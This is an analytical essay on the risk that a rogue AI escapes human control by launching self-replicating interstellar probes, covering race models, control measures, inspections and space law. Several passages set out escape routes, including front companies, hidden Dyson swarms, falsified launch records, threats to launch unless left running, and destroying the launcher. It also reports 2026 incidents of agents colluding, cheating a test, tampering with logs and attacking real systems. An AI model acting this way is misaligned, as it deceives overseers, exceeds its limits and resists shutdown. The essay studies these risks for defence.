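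A difference in speed matters more the farther away the target is. By the pursuit formula, if both sides leave together for a target a billion light-years away, craft travelling at 81 per cent of *c* arrive about 15 million years before craft at 80 per cent. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson gives an example with a nearer target. Craft at 51 per cent of *c* reach the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years sooner than craft at 50 per cent, so it makes no difference whether the slower side launched a decade or a thousand years earlier.

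The head start still matters over shorter distances. If the colony's craft travel at 80 per cent of *c* and leave 49 years before people's craft, which travel at 81 per cent, they stay ahead for about the first 3,200 light-years. With a head start of 1,000 years, they stay ahead for about 65,000 light-years, most of the way across the Galaxy. The slower side could therefore keep many nearby stars and still lose almost every other galaxy.

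Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, argues that advanced civilisations should expand at similar speeds. Going faster must become much harder somewhere below the speed of light, so they should all find roughly the same practical limit. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) adds that travel between galaxies takes far longer than anything else in the expansion, so a civilisation should spread almost as fast as its spacecraft fly. The paper uses this to justify giving every expanding civilisation the same speed.

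That is reasonable for estimating how much of the universe civilisations have filled, but the outcome of a race is much more sensitive to speed. At a billion light-years, the colony's advantage of at most 8.7 years would disappear if people's craft were faster by four parts in a billion. If one side's craft were consistently even slightly faster, that side would get nearly all the distant galaxies. If speeds varied at random from one craft to the next by more than four parts in a billion, the two sides' galaxies would end up mixed together.

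Delays on the way can also matter. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, compared two kinds of civilisation. One spread at 52 per cent of *c* but took 100 million years to fill each region, and the other spread at 50 per cent but took only ten million. The faster kind gained more space if it appeared early, while there was still plenty of room, but the less delayed kind did better in a crowded universe. A rogue AI that stopped to use every star before moving on could therefore lose space to people who sent craft ahead.

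### Sandberg's race between two groups

Sandberg concludes that if two groups of the same species start from the same place at the same time and try to claim the universe, the group with more resources wins everything, provided it can see what the other is doing. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places and uses its extra resources to make them faster.

In his model, a group turns a fraction *f* of its available mass into probes and the rest into energy to launch them. If it loses nothing in the conversion, then

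*v* = *c* × √(1 − *f*²)

A group that puts half its mass into probes reaches 86.6 per cent of *c*. A rival with 1 per cent more mass that builds the same probes would use a slightly smaller fraction of its mass for them and reach 86.9 per cent. Over a billion light-years, that would put it 3.8 million years ahead.

The weaker group can respond by sending fewer, faster probes to the targets it wants most. If the stronger group sees this, it can do the same and still win those targets, though it may have to give up others at first. The weaker group therefore does best by surprising the stronger one, either by hiding its choice of targets or by launching early in secret, and a rogue AI might do both.

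More resources also stop helping once both sides reach the practical speed limit. The outcome of each launch then depends on whose probe happens to survive, and Sandberg compares extra probes to lottery tickets. A real race might reach this point quickly, because Armstrong and Sandberg found that a full Dyson swarm could collect enough energy within hours to power their launches to every reachable galaxy. If people had a swarm around the Sun, the colony's advantage of two bright stars might therefore matter much less than the quality of its engines.

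A group that starts with less can also catch up by settling nearby stars first. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group flies 200 light-years at 83 per cent of *c* and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55 per cent, so the trip would take 361 years. If it first gathers resources from the stars around it, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. Gathering for less than seven years isn't enough, and after more than 40 the other group is too far ahead. Sandberg points out that the richer group made a mistake by not claiming those nearby stars itself.

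For people facing a rogue colony, this suggests settling the stars around the Sun before racing for other galaxies, provided that doesn't take too long. They might want to claim distant galaxies even if they had no use for them. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that a dominant group could send almost everywhere, to sit quietly and stop others from settling. But people would then be launching their own self-replicating probes, and would have to trust the probes to follow instructions for billions of years.

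### When the simple division fails

Sandberg assumes that nobody can take claimed territory by force, and the model for Earth and the colony is built on the same assumption. It is doubtful when both sides arrive at nearly the same time. If both sides start together and travel at half the speed of light, neither reaches any galaxy more than 8.7 years before the other. JordanStone guessed that a new colony stays vulnerable for about 20 years. Arriving first might therefore not be enough to keep a galaxy, and the two sides might have to fight for it or agree on a border.

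The AI might also send its first probe straight to Andromeda instead of Alpha Centauri. That probe would be harder to catch, but its descendants would claim little of the rest of the universe. At half the speed of light, people could start 1,000 years after it and lose only about 0.01 per cent of distant directions, because by the time its descendants were ready to launch, people's craft would already be almost as far from home in every direction as Andromeda is. The AI could claim much more by sending probes directly to a great many galaxies at once, since people who started later at the same speed couldn't reach any of those galaxies first. That would take a much larger launch than one escaping probe, and far more reliable machinery.

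The counts would also change if the standard theory of cosmic expansion were wrong. Ord explains that they depend on dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion accelerate. If the expansion stopped accelerating, a craft could in principle reach any number of galaxies, given enough time. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, leaving much less time for settlement. Current measurements are consistent with the standard theory but don't rule out either alternative.

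Other civilisations could also reduce the loss. In Olson's main example from 2014, expanding civilisations are common enough to have filled about 88 per cent of the universe already. A civilisation that set out today at half the speed of light would end up, on average, with a region equal in volume to a cube about 680 million light-years on each side. At Ord's density, that is about 280,000 galaxies instead of 2.5 billion. Olson chose the example for its convenient timescales, not because he thought it the most likely. If the universe is anything like this, though, a rogue launch would deprive people of very few galaxies beyond those that other civilisations would have taken anyway.

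### How bad it is to lose half the stars

If the value of the future grows in proportion to its resources, losing half the galaxies is half as bad as losing all of them. The table takes three of the value functions used earlier to describe an AI's goals and applies them to people. It assumes people could otherwise have had 10<sup>21</sup> stars, which is within the range Ord's figures give for travel at half the speed of light. Each entry is the share of the future's value that people lose.

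| What people keep | Value is *n*, the number of stars | Value is log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *n*) | Value is *n* / (*n* + 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the stars | 50% | 1.4% | Almost nothing |
| Only the Milky Way | Almost everything | 46% | Almost nothing |
| Only the Sun | Almost everything | 99% | 99.9% |

Someone who holds the first view should care a great deal about a delay of a few years, since each year could mean losing many millions of galaxies. On the third view, people need only a few thousand stars for a nearly ideal future, and it hardly matters who gets the rest. On either view, being confined to the Solar System would be a disaster.

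The number of stars a civilisation holds may also matter less than when it uses them. Ord notes that the least energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, and space is getting colder. In 500 billion years, a civilisation might be able to do a trillion times as much computing with the same energy as it could today. In principle, a civilisation that waited until then could compute as much with one galaxy as it could by using up a trillion galaxies now. Ord treats this as an upper bound, because it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such temperatures. Sandberg warns that early conflict could waste most of the universe's resources, even though powering the expansion takes very little of them.

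For a colony spreading at half the speed of light, Olson's formula implies that about 70 per cent of the volume it eventually settles is too far away to send even one signal home. An AI that cared only about its home galaxy would gain nothing by settling that volume. But the expansion would continue if each new colony valued settling the next galaxy for its own sake. Olson compares these distant places to great-great-grandchildren, whom we can value although we'll never meet them.

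### If the AI's future has some value

So far, the calculation has treated everything the AI takes as worthless. To allow for other possibilities, suppose that value grows with the number of galaxies. Let *h* be the value of an average galaxy if people get it and *w* its value if the AI does. If the AI takes a share *s* of the galaxies that people would have settled, the loss, averaged over all of those galaxies, is

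*s* × (*h* − *w*)

If *s* is 0.5 and *h* is 1, filling a galaxy with paperclips (*w* = 0) gives a loss of 0.5. If the AI's descendants led lives half as valuable as the lives people would have created (*w* = 0.5), the loss would be 0.25. If *w* were equal to *h*, there would be no loss by this measure, though people might still object that they had not been consulted.

The loss also depends on what people would have done with the galaxies. Olson expects that the first people to launch self-replicating probes will belong to a small, secretive and dogmatic group, something like a cult. The future they create might not be much better than the AI's. If people would never have left the solar system, they would lose nothing when an AI took over distant galaxies.

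They could still have reason to regret the launch if the AI filled those galaxies with suffering, because *w* would then be negative. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the AI's galaxies would be worthless and a 10 per cent chance that each would contain suffering ten times as bad as a human galaxy would be good. The average value of *w* is then −1. If the AI took half the galaxies, the expected loss would be the same as if it took them all and left them empty.

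This possibility also complicates the view that a few thousand stars are enough for people. Someone can believe that more happy lives eventually add very little, but that every additional tortured mind matters as much as the first. That person would care far more about what the AI would do with the stars than about how many of them people keep.

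## Is the launch the decisive moment, or is control lost earlier?

The launch causes these losses only if people still had a future in space when the probe left. If the AI had already taken over the Earth for good, the launch changed very little, because the takeover had already ended that future.

How often that would be true depends mainly on how easily an AI could launch a probe without first taking over the Earth. Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over for good, and launches a probe in 90 per cent of those cases. If it has only a 1 per cent chance of launching when it doesn't take over, ten in every eleven launches would come from an AI that had already won. If that chance were 10 per cent, half of them would come from an AI that people had defeated or could still defeat.

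### What a launch needs

| What the AI needs | How it might get it without controlling the Earth | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A working design | Research on stolen or rented computers | Parts of the design need tests with real hardware |
| Industry | Orders through front companies, or a job running somebody's factories | The seed must be able to make all its own parts, which no existing factory can do |
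| Power | The supply of a large data centre, if the probe is very light | People would probably notice the diversion |
| Access to space | Room on a commercial rocket | The rocket can't bring the probe anywhere near interstellar speed |
| Time | Secrecy, or an innocent explanation | Building a launcher is slow and hard to hide |

Greater intelligence would help most with design. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who comments online as kokotajlod, has discussed whether a million superintelligent AIs could develop self-replicating nanotechnology, a similar problem, within a few years. His wild guess is that there is about a 50 per cent chance of something like it. But he assumes the AIs have an obedient nation of human workers, and he accepts that the work would probably be much harder in secret. He expects that if it took ten years or longer, the AIs would have better ways to take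 over the world. A probe's seed might be just as hard to develop, and an AI that commands a nation has already won much of the contest for control on Earth.

Secrecy is also a problem for Stone's three-stage account, in which rivals compete for the Earth, then the solar system, then the Galaxy. He suggests that somebody could start building a Dyson swarm while pretending to mine asteroids. Telescopes on Earth could hardly see the thin collectors edge-on, and the work could take place on the far side of the Sun. Even so, he is only about 20 per cent sure that anyone could hide it, and even then only for a short time.

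One reader thought even this was too generous, comparing the gap between today's small space projects and a self-replicating factory in the asteroid belt to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing that gap quickly would take a research programme bigger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret.

That is a strong objection if the AI has to start from today's industry, but people may build much of what it needs. In one of Stone's scenarios, advanced AI arrives in 2030, and one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them uses its mines to build solar panels about five years before anyone else. Stone is worried about the company's owners, but if an AI ran the company's machines, it could have mines, factories and power in space without having conquered anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that rapid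 AI progress might bring, warns that competition could lead people to hand over more and more of society's work to AI in this way.

If space industry is still as small as it is today, an AI that can launch an interstellar probe has therefore probably won already. The claim is much weaker once AI runs a large industry beyond the Earth. The decisive launch might then be an ordinary flight carrying a seed factory to an asteroid, where the AI could build everything else, including the interstellar launcher.

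### Could growth on Earth settle the matter?

Kokotajlo also doubts that Stone's race for the Sun would begin with one side far ahead. Technology that lets industry copy itself in space should work on Earth too. Everyone with the technology would start growing as fast as possible, because a one-year lead would be decisive. He therefore doesn't expect such a lead to open up between rivals with the same technology.

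But growth on Earth has a limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that people could multiply the world's energy supply by 100 by collecting the sunlight that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts, and that industrial output could eventually double every few years, or even every few months. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings. At one doubling a month, a country that started a year early would reach that level within seven months, and a rival could match it within seven months of starting. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to stop the rival or to move into space, where over a billion times as much energy is available.

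Stone replies that a country falling behind on Earth could overtake the leader by going into space first. It might already have mines there, or make an enormous investment that others thought reckless. But he doesn't think energy would decide everything. He says he would still be afraid of a superintelligence on Earth even if he owned a Dyson swarm run by roughly human-level AI.

Rapid industrial growth on Earth would make a lone escape less promising. If industry grew a hundredfold in seven months, a probe travelling at 10 per cent of *c* would cover little more than 1 per cent of the distance to Alpha Centauri in that time. Its pursuers could then be far stronger than the AI had been at launch. If only the AI had such technology, it could probably win on Earth and wouldn't need to escape.

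### What AI systems did outside their limits in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how AI systems can act outside their limits, though neither came close to a space launch. In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work separately on a very hard hacking test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. These agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report, describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days.

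In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agent that had created the board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its work to a new agent with more resources. An AI that launched a probe shortly before people shut it down would also be handing its work to a successor.

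In the second incident, testers told Anthropic's Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found that a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet, and Claude models broke into real systems. An AI running a launch site could make a similar mistake and launch a real probe, thinking it was an exercise.

One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the OpenAI incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one. Earlier that year, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

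These findings make it more plausible that an AI could get computers and some unsupervised time. They provide little evidence about the other items in the table, because the agents worked entirely on computers that people had built and powered, and never had to refine metal or get hardware into orbit. The hack also took days, whereas building an interstellar launcher would probably take years. Staying unnoticed for that long would be much harder, especially once the AI needed suppliers and construction sites.

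### If people regain control after a probe has left

The launch would matter most if people lost control for a while and then regained it. Suppose an AI takes over a large space company but not the world's governments. It launches a probe at 10 per cent of *c*, and a month later people shut down every copy of the AI on Earth. They are back in control of Earth and have a long future ahead of them, but they still have to catch the probe.

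Recovering would use up some of the time people had for the chase. A pursuer travelling at twice the probe's speed would have 22 years to leave. If people needed 12 years to rebuild, they would have ten left to build the craft and its launcher. If the probe were much faster, a slow recovery would make the chase hopeless.

How people defeated the AI would therefore affect their chance of catching the probe. An electromagnetic pulse or a worldwide internet shutdown, two measures the RAND study examined, could cripple the industry needed for the pursuit. A more careful campaign would do less damage but might give the AI time to launch more probes. People would also want to capture the AI's launcher intact, since they could use it to send a light, fast missile after the probe. The AI would therefore have good reason to destroy the launcher as soon as the last probe had left.

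People might not know a probe existed. If the AI had altered the launch records and nobody had seen the launch, people would have to decide whether to send guards to nearby stars on suspicion alone. The AI could also bluff by threatening to launch a probe unless people left it running, or by claiming that one had already gone, and people would have no quick way to disprove it.

This case requires an AI strong enough to launch probes but too weak to keep control of Earth. That seems unlikely while space industry is small, but it would be easier to imagine if AI ran most of the machinery in space while people still controlled the governments and armies on Earth.

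### Inspections, bans and monitors

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* comes closest to proposing launch inspections. It suggests that new space laws could allow travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement, or only after someone had verified that the purpose was scientific. The rule is meant to stop countries and companies from grabbing resources, but it would also give inspectors a reason to look for a rogue AI's probe.

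Inspectors would have trouble finding the seed, which could be hidden in almost any cargo if it weighed 30 grams. They would do better to look for the equipment needed to send it to another star, such as very large lasers, coilguns and fusion engines, and for any factory able to copy itself. They would also have to inspect asteroids and moons, because an AI that already had a factory there wouldn't need to launch anything else from Earth.

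JordanStone's 2025 advice to delay settlement went further, since he wanted to ban interstellar travel. A ban would barely hold people back for now, since the forecasting site Metaculus gave 2248 as its median date for sending people to another star. A rogue AI wouldn't obey the ban, but it could no longer pass off an interstellar launcher as a legitimate project.

A ban could do serious harm if a probe escaped anyway, because it would hold back the pursuers and let the colony claim stars unopposed. It would need an exception for that case. Forethought describes "if… then" rules that take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A similar rule could lift the ban if astronomers detected a rogue launch.

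A government powerful enough to enforce the ban might also never give up that power. Forethought suggests that major new laws should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless renewed. Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade governments outside the United States to join.

AI monitors on board could protect the missions that people do send by stopping a hidden copy of a rogue AI from taking over the ship. Finnveden expects interstellar travel to be so slow and difficult that, if people solve alignment, they will have very capable AIs and plenty of time to design such safeguards first. But people would have to be sure that a monitor wouldn't cooperate with the AI it was watching. The agents in the OpenAI test cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

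Jacob Watts, a reader of JordanStone's essay, suggested a less powerful monitor that would look only for a few dangerous activities, delete everything else it saw, and alert others without acting itself. Stone wondered whether help could arrive in time, but he was thinking of vacuum decay, which gives no warning. An interstellar launcher takes much longer to build, so a monitor in the solar system could raise the alarm early.

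Inspecting launchers and self-replicating factories looks like the most useful of these precautions, because it could expose an AI's preparations before it had taken over anything. None of the precautions would help much after a complete takeover. JordanStone thinks the most practical response for now is to work on AI alignment.

### What space law covers now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space. It also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do there, which gives them a legal basis for inspecting launches. But Forethought points out that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would break the treaty. American law lets companies keep what they mine from asteroids, and the Artemis Accords, non-binding agreements between the United States and other countries, support the same approach. Stone concludes that building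 a Dyson swarm is currently legal.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that countries should agree on rules well before anybody can settle other stars, because star systems will probably be easier to defend than to attack. Clear rules would also make other countries more likely to step in against a resource grab while they still could. The paper compares such a grab to the expansion of Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours.

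Law wouldn't deter a rogue AI directly, but it could affect the companies that sold parts to the AI or ran its launches. It could also give governments the authority to seize a suspicious launcher without first proving that an AI was behind it. But the governments concerned don't discuss such rules seriously, according to Forethought, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

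### Why more settlements could raise the risk again

Precautions on Earth would cover only one place from which a rogue AI could launch. In a comment on JordanStone's 2025 essay, Ord used a simple model to show what might happen as people settled more planets. In each century, every planet has a chance *p* of destroying its own civilisation and a much smaller chance *q* of destroying all of them. If at least one planet survives the century, its people can resettle the others. With *n* planets, the chance of losing everything in a century is

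*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

When the risks are small, this is roughly *p*<sup>*n*</sup> + *nq*. The first term, the chance that every planet fails separately, shrinks very quickly as people add planets. The second term, the chance that one planet destroys them all, grows with each new planet.

Ord sets *p* at 10 per cent and *q* at one in a million. His example of an unstoppable disaster is vacuum collapse, but people might be able to stop a rogue probe. The last column therefore assumes that *q* is the chance of a rogue launch and that defenders defeat 99 per cent of the probes.

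| Independent planets | Risk per century with Ord's figures | Risk if defenders stop 99% of rogue probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 0.0001% |
| 8 | 0.0008% | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |

With Ord's figures, a civilisation is safest with six planets. Better defences raise that number only to eight, but they make a much larger civilisation far less dangerous. Ord stresses that his numbers are arbitrary. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent a century with 100 billion settlements, each settlement's chance of causing such a disaster would have to be about one in ten trillion a century.

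The model treats each planet's risk as independent. Another reader, MichaelStJules, objected when Stone made the same assumption. We may not know whether such a disaster is possible, and every century without one is evidence that it isn't. Suppose we start out 90 per cent sure that no rogue probe could ever defeat everyone, and otherwise accept Ord's figures. With a million settlements, the risk in the first century would be about 6 per cent. After five centuries without a disaster, it would fall to 0.05 per cent. Stone replied that a civilisation might never be able to tell a risk of zero from a very small one.

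People could also reduce the risk by limiting what settlements can do. JordanStone considers capping each one's resources, with a stronger power to enforce the cap. This might prevent disasters that take a star's worth of energy to cause. Self-replicating spacecraft are easier to make, so he has to assume for this plan that they aren't a threat.

Ord suggests that most settlements could have little advanced technology, or that their people could live in virtual worlds with no way of affecting anything outside. Such people could neither launch a rogue probe nor stop one. They would need machines to guard them, and machines capable of fighting off a rogue AI's probes could probably build and launch probes of their own.
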